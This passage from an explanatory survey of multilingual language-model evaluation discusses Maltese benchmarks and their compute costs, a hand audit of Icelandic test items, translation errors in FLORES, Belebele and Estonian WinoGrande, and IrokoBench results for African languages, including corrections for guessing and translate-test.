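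The baseline scores also depend on the training settings. Chaudhary and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned BERTu on the news categories, with splits of the same size, and got a macro-F1 of 67.0, compared with 58.3 in MELABench. The two teams used different learning rates, among other things. Researchers can therefore tune the small model's training as well as the prompts in such comparisons.

Format explains some of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning, because fine-tuning teaches a model both the task and the style the test expects, while a zero-shot prompt often describes only the task. In *Polite on the Surface, Broken in Practice*, Shuvo, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested models on writing formal letters and dialogues in Bangla. A fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B reached a chrF of 46.6, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, got 41.0 without examples. Gemini rose to 45.7 when the prompt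 spelled out the required structure. On BLEU, which is stricter about wording, their best small model kept a clear lead, 17.7 to 9.1.

### A perfect score

On the sentiment task, the fine-tuned mT5-Small scored 100.0. Micallef and Borg are unsure why, but they suggest that the task is simple and that the mixture of Maltese and English in the comments may help multilingual models.

Neither explanation fits the other results well. XLM-R, which is also multilingual and was fine-tuned on the same sentences, scored 59.6. BERTu, which is far better at Maltese, scored 83.0. Online comments contain sarcasm and mixed feelings, on which human annotators sometimes disagree, so a model that learned only from the text should get a few wrong. Overlap between the training and test parts could produce such a score, but it would have helped the other fine-tuned models too. A fault specific to how mT5 received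 its data, such as a label included in the input, is more likely. Micallef and Borg fine-tuned mT5 only once per task, whereas they averaged five runs for BERTu, so there was no second mT5 run to compare.

Whatever the cause, a test on which one small model gets a perfect score can't show that another model is better. The newer dataset in *SentiMalti* (Caruana, Vella and colleagues, 2026) leaves more room for improvement. It adds 2,327 sentences from YouTube, Reddit and Facebook, labelled positive, negative or neutral, to the older data, for a total of 3,772. A fine-tuned BERTu (68.4) and Aya-101 given five examples (68.7) effectively tied. BERTu was better at telling positive from negative, while Aya-101 chose "neutral" too often.

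### What prompting and fine-tuning cost

Micallef and Borg estimated the number of arithmetic operations that each approach needs, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Fine-tuning for one task | Answering one item |
|---|---|---|
| BERTu | 1.54 × 10¹⁶ | 3.28 × 10¹⁰ |
| mT5-Small | 7.19 × 10¹⁵ | 7.14 × 10⁹ |
| Aya-101 | none | 5.84 × 10¹² |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | none | 5.06 × 10¹³ |

Each item costs Aya-101 about 180 times as much as BERTu. Fine-tuning therefore pays for itself after a certain number of items:

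break-even point = cost of fine-tuning / (cost per item when prompting − cost per item of the small model).

BERTu breaks even at about 2,650 items against Aya-101 and about 300 against Llama 3. A news portal with thousands of articles to sort would quickly pass that point, but a researcher with 200 comments would not reach it. Micallef and Borg also divide performance by total cost, and on this measure the large models fall further behind as the number of items grows.

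The calculation leaves out pretraining. Micallef, Gatt and colleagues trained BERTu for about 53 hours on 8 to 16 A100 GPUs. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this took at least 600 times as many operations as fine-tuning for one task. If all of that were counted against a single task, BERTu would have to process more than 1.5 million items before it used less total computation than Aya-101. That would be unfair to BERTu, because Aya-101 also had to be pretrained and both models now serve many tasks. But the computation for pretraining matters for a language that has no model like BERTu yet, because someone must first collect a corpus and train one.

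Labels also cost money. The training sets range from 595 comments to a million sentence pairs, and Belebele and FLORES-200 have no baseline because they have no training data. Prompting needs only the test set and perhaps one example, so it is the cheaper way to find out whether a task is feasible.

### Larger models on Maltese

MELABench covers open models of up to 15 billion parameters. Micallef and Borg couldn't run the classification tasks on ChatGPT 4o because they had no access to its label probabilities, and they tested it on only four of the writing tasks. ChatGPT beat the fine-tuned mT5-Small at turning facts into sentences, with a chrF of 61.8 against 31.6. The two were about level on headlines. ChatGPT scored lower on OPUS-100, with 69.7 against 75.9, but mT5-Small was trained on a million sentence pairs from the same collection. Their advice to prefer small trained models for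 Maltese rests mostly on comparisons with other fairly small models.

Hakimov and colleagues report newer results, with all instructions in the language of the game. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of games a model completes without breaking the rules, multiplied by how well it plays them.

| Model | English | Maltese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 75.6 |
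| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.6 | 40.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 50.6 | 34.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 68.2 | 32.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 54.6 | 12.3 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 21.4 | 2.3 |

GPT-5.4 plays as well from Maltese instructions as from English ones, so the penalty that Micallef and Borg found isn't a fixed property of the language. The open models vary widely. Mistral-Large-3 has 675 billion parameters but scores far below the much smaller Qwen and Gemma in Maltese, which agrees with MELABench's finding that size helps little without exposure to the language. Small differences in this table are less meaningful, because each model played 400 games per language in a single run. GPT-5.4 scored 74.1 in Romanian, which has far more text than Maltese, and flaws in the translated game files may partly explain that score.

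In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back. Scores closely followed each language's share of web text, but the gap between languages has been narrowing with successive model releases. Progress in Maltese fits this trend. MLRS's public leaderboard, *MELABench*, accepts results for models that the original study left out, and MLRS asks submitters at what stage of training, if any, the model was exposed to Maltese.

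The games can also miss clumsy or ungrammatical language that a reader would notice, because the program checks only whether a move follows the rules and reaches the goal. *AI-based translation quality for low-resource languages* (Portelli, 2026) examined the errors ChatGPT and Google Translate made when translating 20 Italian texts, about 6,000 words, into Maltese and English. Google Translate made almost three times as many errors in Maltese as in English, and ChatGPT made over seven times as many.

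## Icelandic: checking benchmark items by hand

Portelli's error counts for Maltese also matter for testing, because many tests in smaller languages are machine translations from English, and often no speaker of the language has read the items. For Icelandic, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*) sampled 1,736 items from twelve benchmarks and judged each one by hand.

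### Two leaderboards, three labels

The benchmarks come from the two public leaderboards for Icelandic. Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, runs one, which compared 59 models on six tests in October 2025. EuroEval, a project covering 18 European languages, runs the other, which has more tests. Both use Belebele and WinoGrande-IS. In WinoGrande-IS, a model chooses which of two nouns fills a gap in a sentence. Each leaderboard also has its own machine translation of ARC, a set of American grade-school science questions.

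Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics and language processing, labelled every item in a random sample of 10% of each dataset, up to 250 items. "OK" meant a valid item, "F" meant a flawed item with errors in spelling, grammar or vocabulary, and "IC" meant an item with a worse problem, such as a wrong answer key or an obviously poor machine translation.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their version treats the labels as ordered, so a disagreement between OK and IC counts more than one between F and IC.

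| Benchmark | Origin of the items | Items checked | Alpha | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag-IS | machine translation | 250 of 9,368 | 0.22 | none valid, nearly all severely flawed |
| MMLU-IS | machine translation | 28 of 277 | 0.31 | under 10% valid |
| ARC (EuroEval) | machine translation | 112 of 1,116 | 0.39 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| ARC (Miðeind) | machine translation, names localised | 112 of 1,119 | 0.61 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
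| MultiWikiQA-IS | written by a language model | 250 of 5,004 | 0.71 | under half valid |
| IcelandicQA | written by a language model, corrected by people | 200 of 2,000 | 0.54 | much better, with some errors |
| Belebele-IS | human translation, according to its makers | 90 of 900 | 0.49 | rather few valid |
| WinoGrande-IS | human translation, localised | 109 of 1,088 | 0.54 | none severely flawed |
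| NQiI | questions from people | 213 of 2,132 | 0.73 | some mismatched questions and answers |
| ScaLA-IS | Icelandic text, altered by a program | 102 of 1,024 | 0.52 | some wrong labels |
| IceEC | proofread Icelandic text | 250 of 58,239 | 0.63 | some wrong labels |

The twelfth benchmark, Miðeind's test of spotting grammatical errors, contributed only 20 items.

### Translated by machine, written by a model

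HellaSwag asks which ending best continues a short description, and none of the three annotators accepted any of its 250 sampled items. This suggests that at most about 1.2% of the whole set is likely to be valid. Ingimundarson and colleagues recommend discarding the benchmark. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, did little better.

The two ARC translations differ by 35 percentage points in their share of valid items, far more than chance would produce with 112 items each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both, so its instructions or the checks afterwards must have differed. EuroEval's published version contains a "question" consisting of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times, although the project's software has a filter for such items. Miðeind's version replaces English names with Icelandic ones, which generally works but turned Louis Pasteur into Louis Guðmundsson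 in a question about the process Pasteur invented.

In a 2024 competition for translation systems, human graders scored English-to-Icelandic translations by people at 93.1 out of 100 and those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 81.9. Newer models probably translate better, but a test translated by an older model keeps that model's errors until someone corrects them. *Cross-Lingual QA as a Stepping Stone for Monolingual Open QA in Icelandic* (2022) reports a check of 100 machine-translated questions, 80 of which kept their full meaning.

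Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the questions and answers of MultiWikiQA from Wikipedia articles in 306 languages. One Icelandic item, based on an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal, asks which couple had the son Sigurjón Nordal. The expected answer is Salvör's parents, but the article mentions no Sigurjón. Crowd workers had earlier rated the fluency of 150 Icelandic items at about 2.68 out of 3, but a fluent question can still make no sense, so that rating couldn't catch a fault like this one.

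IcelandicQA also started from a language model and Icelandic Wikipedia. In *WikiQA-IS*, Arnardóttir, Einarsson and colleagues (2025) had a GPT-4 model write the 2,000 question-answer pairs, which people then verified and corrected. The corrected set did much better in the audit, but different models wrote the two sets, so correction may not account for the whole difference.

Items written by people were sometimes flawed too. NQiI, which was intended for research on retrieving answers, pairs a question about the capital of Bolivia with a passage about Kim Jong-Un. ScaLA deletes a word or swaps two neighbouring words to make a sentence ungrammatical, but some Icelandic sentences are still correct after the change. Its developers had checked the method only on a sample of Danish. EuroEval treats every sentence that a proofreader changed in the Icelandic Error Corpus (IceEC) as ungrammatical,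 but 39 of the 250 sampled cases were corrections of style. In these cases the original Icelandic was authentic, but people who didn't know the material introduced the flaws when they turned it into a test.

### How people translated FLORES-200 and Belebele

The audit's results for Belebele were surprising because its makers had paid for human translation throughout. Its passages come from FLORES-200, which *No Language Left Behind* (NLLB Team, 2022) describes. The 3,001 English sentences in FLORES-200 come from 842 articles on Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage. Translators had to be native speakers with at least two years' experience, or three if they had no relevant degree. For each language, translators and independent reviewers first agreed on spelling, script and borrowed words. All the translators then translated the same 200 sentences and received the reviewers' comments before work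 on the full set began. At the end, the reviewers graded a 20% sample, and a language needed a score of 90% to enter the benchmark. The process took an average of 119 days per language.

Icelandic was added earlier, in the 101-language version. Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, forbade translators to use translation engines, but still found that copying from them was the most significant problem their automatic checks looked for. They therefore flagged a sentence if it scored above 50 on a variant of BLEU against an engine's output and, where two engines covered the language, was also at least 20 points closer to one engine than to the other. If more than 10% of a language's sentences failed, the agency had to translate again. The check must have stopped a lot of copying, but when both engines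 give nearly the same translation, a copy resembles both and passes.

Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *The Belebele Benchmark*, added 900 multiple-choice questions on 488 of the passages. Annotators wrote them in English over five rounds, and a statistical filter removed about 20% of the last batch as too easy to guess. Translators then put the questions and answers into the other languages while consulting the translated passage, and another person proofread the result. Four of the researchers answered about 30 English questions each and averaged 97.6%. They measured human accuracy only in English, so there is no human score for the Icelandic version.

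### Turkey the bird

Bandarkar and colleagues state that they made Belebele "without the use of machine translation technology", but Ingimundarson and colleagues believe that the Icelandic translators used it at least in part. Their clearest evidence is a question whose answer options are all countries or similar entities. The correct answer is Turkey, but the Icelandic version has *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*, the country.

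A translation engine given only the word "Turkey" could translate it as the bird, but a person who had just read the passage would not. This option was therefore probably machine-translated, and the proofreader missed the error. One item can't show how much of the Icelandic set was machine-translated. The low share of valid items in the sample suggests that other items were too, but poor human translation would also lower that share.

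Other audits have found similar problems in FLORES itself. For *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked one native speaker per language to check 50 sentences.

| Language | Correct sentences, of 50 | Critical errors | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinghpaw (Myanmar) | 1 | 13 | 40 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 |
| Asante Twi (Ghana) | 27 | 0 | 70 |
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 |

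All four scores are below the required 90. The comparison is approximate, because Goyal and colleagues never published their exact formula and Taguchi and colleagues had to devise one. A formula that counts errors per word gives Twi 94 and the others 71 to 86. Many of the errors in South Azerbaijani come from omitting an invisible character that separates letters, which hardly changes what a sentence means. But Jinghpaw has 13 critical errors, which FLORES defines as errors that make a text unfit for use.

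Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, reviewed the public parts of FLORES in full. In the development part, they corrected 6.7% of the sentences in Northern Sotho, 19.1% in isiZulu and 63.4% in Hausa. They suspect machine translation in Hausa, where the organisation Planned Parenthood had become *Iyayen Tsararru*, roughly "planned parents". In the Hausa test part they corrected only 6.9%, but they changed those sentences about twice as heavily. The test part may be better, or its reviewers may have changed only the worst sentences, so the correction rate alone is not a reliable measure of data quality.

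### What unanswerable items do to a score

Suppose a test has four options per question, and a share f of its items is so damaged that nobody could work out the answer. A model answers the sound items correctly with probability a and guesses on the rest. Its measured accuracy is

(1 − f) × a + f / 4.

The next table compares a strong model (a = 0.9) with a weaker one (a = 0.6).

| Share of unanswerable items | Strong model | Weaker model | Gap |
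|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 |
| 0.2 | 77.0% | 53.0% | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 15.0 |

When a fifth of the items are unanswerable, the strong model loses 13 points. If it also scores 90% on the English original, a reader will conclude that it is 13 points worse in Icelandic, when the gap comes entirely from the faulty items. Every comparison of the same questions across languages runs this risk, including IrokoBench's comparison of English and African languages.

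If a fraction f of the items is damaged, the models still rank in the same order, but the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − f. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items, so a test with half its items damaged may distinguish models no better than an undamaged test a quarter of its size.

Under these assumptions, the strong model would score 66% on EuroEval's ARC, where 37% of items are severely flawed, and 85% on Miðeind's version, where 7% are. That is a difference of 19 points on the same science questions.

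A wrong answer key is worse than an unanswerable question, because a good model reliably gives the correct answer and has it marked wrong. If the key is wrong for a fifth of the four-option items, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three options scores 72.7%. If those items were unanswerable instead and the model guessed at random on them, it would score 77%.

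### Right answers to badly translated questions

The calculation assumes that a flawed item gives no information about the model, which the evidence shows is too pessimistic. A language model can often work out the intended meaning of a clumsy sentence. It may recognise an English idiom behind a literal translation, or have memorised the English original, as in the Gospel of John test. A model that knows English may even understand *kalkúnn*, because the bird and the country share a name in English, while an Icelander who knows no English would have more trouble with it.

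Researchers in Estonia measured the effect. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025), in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, had a translation student and a professional translator put the WinoGrande test into Estonian, and compared the result with translations by GPT-4o. A translator marked 246 of 1,617 comparable items (15.2%) in which the machine had altered the meaning. Four fairly large open models, given three solved examples, averaged as follows:

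| Items | Machine translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine altered the meaning (246) | 66.1% | 77.9% |
| Machine kept the meaning (1,371) | 70.8% | 74.1% |

WinoGrande has two options per item, so guessing earns 50%. The models scored 28 points above that on the human version and about 16 points above it on the altered items.

If b is the accuracy on flawed items, the formula becomes (1 − f) × a + f × b. With the Estonian figures, it gives 70.1% for the whole machine translation, compared with 74.7% for the human translation. Deleting every altered item, the obvious remedy after an audit like the Icelandic one, would raise the machine translation's score only to 70.8%, recovering about a seventh of the loss. Most of the loss must therefore come from items whose meaning a translator judged intact, whether through wrong case endings, odd phrasing or something else.

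Some faults raise scores instead of lowering them. One English item says that a girl ate less beans than meat because one of them made her full. In the Estonian machine translation, the verb is singular, so it agrees only with "meat", the right answer. A model could solve the item by grammar alone, without the reasoning the test is supposed to measure.

Translation can also make errors in the original worse. The Estonian translators found 89 English items that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked. The four models scored 56.5% on these items in English, 73.0% on the corrected Estonian versions and 44.9%, which is below chance, on the machine translations.

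Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied English tests, including ARC and MMLU, that DeepL had translated into other EU languages. When a translation contained an error, eight models were 6 to 8 points less likely to answer correctly, after allowing for whether they could answer in English. A model that scores 90% would drop 65 points if it had to guess on an unanswerable four-option item, so a typical translation error does about a tenth of that damage. By GPT-5.2's annotations, errors affected 63% of the answers studied, for an overall loss of about 4.3 points. The 63% is uncertain because GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were. Translation errors also matter in larger languages such as Spanish. Plaza and colleagues (2024), in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*,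 found that they shifted results on the Spanish MMLU, and Thellmann and colleagues put GPT-4's loss there at 6 to 13%.

Thellmann and colleagues also estimated how the models would rank without the errors, and the order hardly changed. But their regression assumes that an error hurts every model equally, so it could hardly have produced a different order. The Estonian results are better evidence that errors have little effect on rankings. All twelve models that Ojastu and colleagues tested rank in the same order on the human translation and on GPT-4o's first translation. The scores themselves do change, however. The five proprietary models averaged 88.2% in English, 87.8% on the human translation and 81.4% on the machine one. Someone with only the machine translation would report a gap of almost seven points between English and Estonian, nearly all of it caused by the translation.

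There is even evidence that machine translation can make a test easier. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models on the same Belebele items in the benchmark's human translations and in new translations by a language model. The models averaged 94.1% on the human versions, 97.7% on the machine versions and 98.8% in English. Scores were higher on the machine translations in all 23 combinations of language and benchmark they compared, but the difference was statistically significant in only 12. Du and colleagues think a language model's translations are easier for other models because they stay closer to the English. Errors in Belebele's human translations could also explain the result. The Icelandic audit makes that explanation hard to dismiss, although Du and colleagues did not test Icelandic.

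### How much weight the audit bears

We therefore can't calculate from the share of valid items how many points models lost, or even be certain whether a benchmark's scores are too low or too high. Ingimundarson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the effect on scores or rankings. Scoring a few models on the items before and after correction, as Ojastu and colleagues did for Estonian, would measure this effect.

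The IC label covers both wrong answer keys, which certainly distort a score, and awkward translations that a model may still understand. The annotators also often knew that a set was machine-translated, which may have made them stricter.

Agreement was questionable on HellaSwag, MMLU and EuroEval's ARC. The low figure for HellaSwag is less worrying because alpha corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly every item gets the same label, as happened there. Suppose two annotators each label 95% of items IC and 5% F, and agree on 92% of them. Chance would give 90.5% agreement, so a chance-corrected score would be only (92 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5) = 0.16. The annotators always agreed on whether a HellaSwag item was valid and disagreed only about how bad it was. The low figure for EuroEval's ARC is more worrying because its labels were spread over all three categories.

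The estimate for MMLU is imprecise because it rests on a sample of 28 items. If two of those items were valid, the 95% range for the share of valid items in the whole set would run from about 2% to 23%. Even 23% is poor, so the verdict stands. For datasets with several splits, the researchers also sampled the training split, which may not contain the items that determine leaderboard scores. The same process usually produced the training and test splits, so their quality is probably similar.

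The worst sets also matter less to the leaderboards than the table suggests. EuroEval marks HellaSwag, MMLU, ARC, Belebele and MultiWikiQA as unofficial for Icelandic, which apparently means it doesn't publish their Icelandic results. Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* uses WinoGrande-IS, the best of the translated sets, along with Belebele and the better version of ARC. But anyone can still run the unofficial tests with EuroEval's software, and a developer who tunes a model to do well on them will be tuning it to bad Icelandic.

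### Correcting items and writing new ones

The obvious remedy is human correction, which has to cover the answers as well as the wording. Native speakers corrected machine translations for *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in over 100 languages. They had to confirm that the meaning was right, the text sounded natural, and the answer marked correct was still the only correct one. The last check would catch an item like the one about Turkey. Giving the machine better instructions is a weaker substitute. Ojastu and colleagues wrote detailed prompts with worked examples, which lowered the share of altered items from 15.2% to 11.8% but left the models' scores about the same.

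Ingimundarson and colleagues would prefer tests originally written in Icelandic, for instance from school materials. In *Icelandic Math Eval*, Einarsson, Haraldsson and colleagues collected 1,027 problems from Icelandic mathematics competitions held between 1984 and 2025. These needed no translation and are unlikely to include US-specific questions, such as the one in ARC about the causes of low rainfall in Nevada. The problems mainly test mathematics, however, so a model that reads Icelandic well can still fail most of them.

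## IrokoBench: the same questions in English and in African languages

*IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores of 16 language models on the same questions in English and in African languages. The Icelandic competition problems don't allow this comparison because they exist only in Icelandic. Questions available in both languages are usually written in English first, and for *IrokoBench* people translated parts of three English tests into the African languages.

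### Three tests and their translators

| Test | Task | English source | Test items per language | Score for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriXNLI | decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | XNLI | 600 | 33.3% |
| AfriMMLU | answer four-option exam questions | MMLU | 500 | 25% |
| AfriMGSM | solve school maths problems that have a number as the answer | MGSM | 250 | about 0 |

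IrokoBench includes English, French and 17 African languages. Vai appears only in the maths test, so the averages for African languages cover the other 16. Swahili versions of XNLI and MGSM already existed.

Adelani and colleagues took five of MMLU's 57 subjects, with 100 questions each: elementary mathematics, high-school geography, high-school microeconomics, international law and global facts. They considered these culturally neutral and easier to translate. Many African countries teach the more technical subjects only in English or French, so translators may have no established terms for them.

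A coordinator for each language recruited professional translators, who took about two months. Translating the 1,020 inference items cost about $550 in South Africa and $356 in Nigeria. Most translators worked from English, but those for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof worked from French. The coordinators corrected poor sentences before the translators were paid. An automatic quality check gave low ratings to the Lingala, Twi and Wolof translations, but these ratings are unreliable because the model behind the check was never trained on those languages.

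GPT-4o solved 210 of the 250 maths problems in English and 143 in isiZulu. The problems were the same in both languages, so harder problems can't explain the difference, but a poor translation could, as in the Icelandic tests.

The labels in the Lingala part of AfriXNLI probably no longer match the sentences. The paper gives scores by language for five models, and all five scored between 31.5% and 33.5% in Lingala, about the score expected from random guessing. They include a small model trained on Lingala text and GPT-4o, which scored 61.0% on the Lingala exam questions. Without Lingala, GPT-4o's average for African languages on this test rises from 64.3% to 66.4%.

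### A maths skill that didn't carry over

| Test | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, African | Gemma 2 27B, English | Gemma 2 27B, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriXNLI | 89.2 | 64.3 | 67.8 | 42.8 |
| AfriMMLU | 87.4 | 60.0 | 75.6 | 39.9 |
| AfriMGSM | 84.0 | 52.6 | 85.6 | 28.5 |

Both models date from 2024, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest. AfroBench found the sharpest contrast between the two in maths, where Gemma solved slightly more problems than GPT-4o in English but about half as many in the African languages. The figures come from each model's best prompt template. GPT-4o's average on AfriMMLU over all five templates was 54.8, compared with 60.0 for its best template.

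The loss in accuracy also depends on the subject. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98% in English to 54% in the African languages on microeconomics, but only from 88% to 75% on elementary maths. In Ewe, it scored 25% in geography and 26% in microeconomics, no better than guessing, but 55% in elementary maths. Maths questions contain digits, which a model can often use without understanding all the words around them.

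### Correcting for guessing

The usual correction for guessing follows from a simple assumption. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy p is

p = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (p − 1/4)/(3/4).

When Ojo and colleagues ran AfriMMLU as part of AfroBench, GPT-4o scored 88.0% in English and 63.1% across 14 African languages. The formula turns these into 84% and 51%. The African-language score is 72% of the English score before correction and 60% after. IrokoBench's African average is lower, at 60.0%, because it includes Ewe and Twi, which AfroBench-Lite leaves out. Without those two languages, the IrokoBench average is also 63.1%.

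After correction for guessing, GPT-4o's 77.4% in Swahili becomes 70%, and its 33.6% in Ewe becomes 11%. The correction also widens every gap between scores by a third, including gaps due to chance, so it does not make a difference between two models any more certain.

AfriMMLU results from 2025 and 2026 are easiest to find for small open models. Yu and colleagues gave each model five solved examples, and the African columns in the table below show their results averaged over the 16 languages. The GPT-4o and Gemma 2 results come from IrokoBench's own runs, without examples.

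| Model | English | African | English, corrected | African, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 60.0 | 83.2 | 46.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.6 | 39.9 | 67.5 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.4 | 38.3 | 76.5 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 73.7 | 36.7 | 65.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 31.7 | 54.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with more African text | 58.0 | 34.1 | 44.1 | 12.2 |

Qwen3 14B, released in 2025, comes within seven corrected points of GPT-4o in English, but its score in the African languages is well under half of GPT-4o's. The last two rows compare a small Llama model before and after additional pretraining on African text, which raised its score by about three corrected points in the African languages and lowered it by ten in English.

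*LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to Latvian and to Giriama, a Bantu language of coastal Kenya that no earlier benchmark had covered. Its 500 questions were drawn at random from all of MMLU. A native speaker corrected a machine translation into Latvian, and a single translator, who was also the coordinator, translated the questions into Giriama.

| Model | English | Latvian | Giriama | Corrected: English | Latvian | Giriama |
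|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 92.8 | 88.8 | 70.8 | 90.4 | 85.1 | 61.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8 | 78.2 | 54.8 | 85.1 | 70.9 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.6 | 75.6 | 53.2 | 78.1 | 67.5 | 37.6 |
| Mistral Large | 80.0 | 49.3 | 35.6 | 73.3 | 32.4 | 14.1 |

The correction widens o1's gap between English and Giriama from 22 points to 29. o1's lead over Claude is much larger in Giriama than in English. Unlike the other three models, o1 reasons at length before answering, which may help it work out a sentence's meaning from the parts it can interpret. Etori and colleagues also found an error in 6% of the Latvian items, where "Not wrong, wrong" had become "Not wrong, Not wrong". They estimate that this error added two points to the gap between English and Latvian, which would be half of o1's gap.

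### Where "know or guess" fails

The formula is accurate only if a model either can identify the right answer or picks one of the four options at random. A model that can rule out two wrong options and then guesses will be right half the time, so the formula overestimates how many answers it can identify. Attractive wrong options can also pull a model's score below the 25% expected from random guessing, which makes the corrected score negative. GPT-4o's 19% in microeconomics in Wolof becomes minus 8%, though random guessing could also produce a score of 19% on 100 questions.

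*AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) tested seven open models on 100 AfriMMLU questions in six African languages. Excluding unreadable answers, the models gave 1,415 right answers and 2,626 wrong ones, an accuracy of 35.0%. By the formula, about 540 of the right answers came from knowledge and the other 875 from guessing.

Awuni and colleagues then took the questions the models had answered correctly and asked them again in a fresh conversation, with the options in a different order. If the formula were right, the models should have repeated all 540 known answers and a quarter of the 875 lucky ones, about 759 in total. They got 611. Unreadable answers probably account for only part of the shortfall, because the models gave few of them the first time. The rest may come from models that favour a particular letter. Such a model gets the point when the right answer is in that position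 and loses it when the answer moves. So for weak models in these languages, even the corrected score is probably too high.

### Translating the questions back into English

Adelani and colleagues also ran a translate-test, with NLLB-200 putting the items into English. The scores below are averages over the three tests.

| Model | English originals | African languages | Translated into English | Change |
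|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 71.7 | 25.6 | 45.4 | +19.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.9 | 30.2 | 43.1 | +12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.5 | 34.0 | 46.5 | +12.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 76.3 | 37.1 | 48.0 | +10.9 |
| Claude Opus | 73.3 | 42.3 | 45.6 | +3.3 |
| Aya-101 | 39.3 | 28.6 | 29.7 | +1.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.6 | 52.9 | 50.9 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 58.3 | 49.1 | −9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.9 | 59.0 | 49.6 | −9.4 |

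Models trained mostly on English gained most from having the questions translated into English, especially in maths, where Gemma gained 17.6 points and Llama 21.0. This suggests that these models already had the skill but the language kept them from using it. Aya-101, built for 101 languages, gained almost nothing because it is weak at these tasks in English too. The three strongest models lost points, presumably because they understood the African text better than NLLB-200 translated it.

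A gain from translation is only a minimum estimate of how much the language lowers a model's score, because translation itself introduces errors. Six models that scored between 73.5 and 86.9 in English all scored between 46.5 and 50.9 after translation, apparently because the translator's quality limited them. Even when NLLB-200 translated the exam questions from French, GPT-4o got 76.4%, compared with 83.2% on the French text and 87.4% on the English originals. The losses when translating from Wolof must be much greater. GPT-4o still gained from translation in Ewe, where its maths score rose from 8.8 to 23.6, because it handled Ewe even worse than the translator did.

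Memorisation can make the gain too large. All three English tests are public, so a model may have memorised some of the questions. Translating an item back into English can bring it close enough to the original wording for the model to recognise it, as Bloomz recognised distorted FLORES sentences. The translation system may also have trained on the test text. NLLB-200 dates from 2022, so it can't have trained on the translations made for IrokoBench, but it could have trained on the Swahili version of XNLI or the English originals, which are older. If the system reproduces a memorised English question, the score is weak evidence of how well it translates anything else. A newer translation system could also have trained on IrokoBench itself.

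Translate-test also changes the language in which the model writes its working. In the maths test, models may write out their steps better in English even if they understood the question perfectly in the African language. The gains of 18 to 21 points therefore combine the effects of reading and reasoning in English. Keeping the question in the African language and asking for the working in English would separate the two effects.

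### Knowledge that came with the English questions

Translated questions can still depend on cultural knowledge from the original. One LAG-MMLU item asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492, according to the nursery rhyme. The answer is "blue", which rhymes with "two" in English. A well-educated Giriama speaker may never have heard the rhyme, while a model trained on American text needs to understand only "Columbus" and "1492" to answer. AfriXNLI draws on letters, telephone conversations, the American magazine *Slate* and material about the attacks of 11 September 2001.

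*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024) measured how much of MMLU depends on such knowledge. Two hundred annotators read 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, with at least three people judging each one. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators said it needed knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. That applied to 792 questions, or 28%. Among those that involved a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 1.1% African culture. In the humanities, 68% of questions were culturally sensitive, compared with about 3% in science and mathematics.

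Singh and colleagues released all of MMLU in 42 languages and recommend reporting the two groups of questions separately. The translations started as Google Translate output and vary in quality. A language counted as "community translated" once volunteers had worked on 50 samples. Several African languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Shona, have only the machine version.

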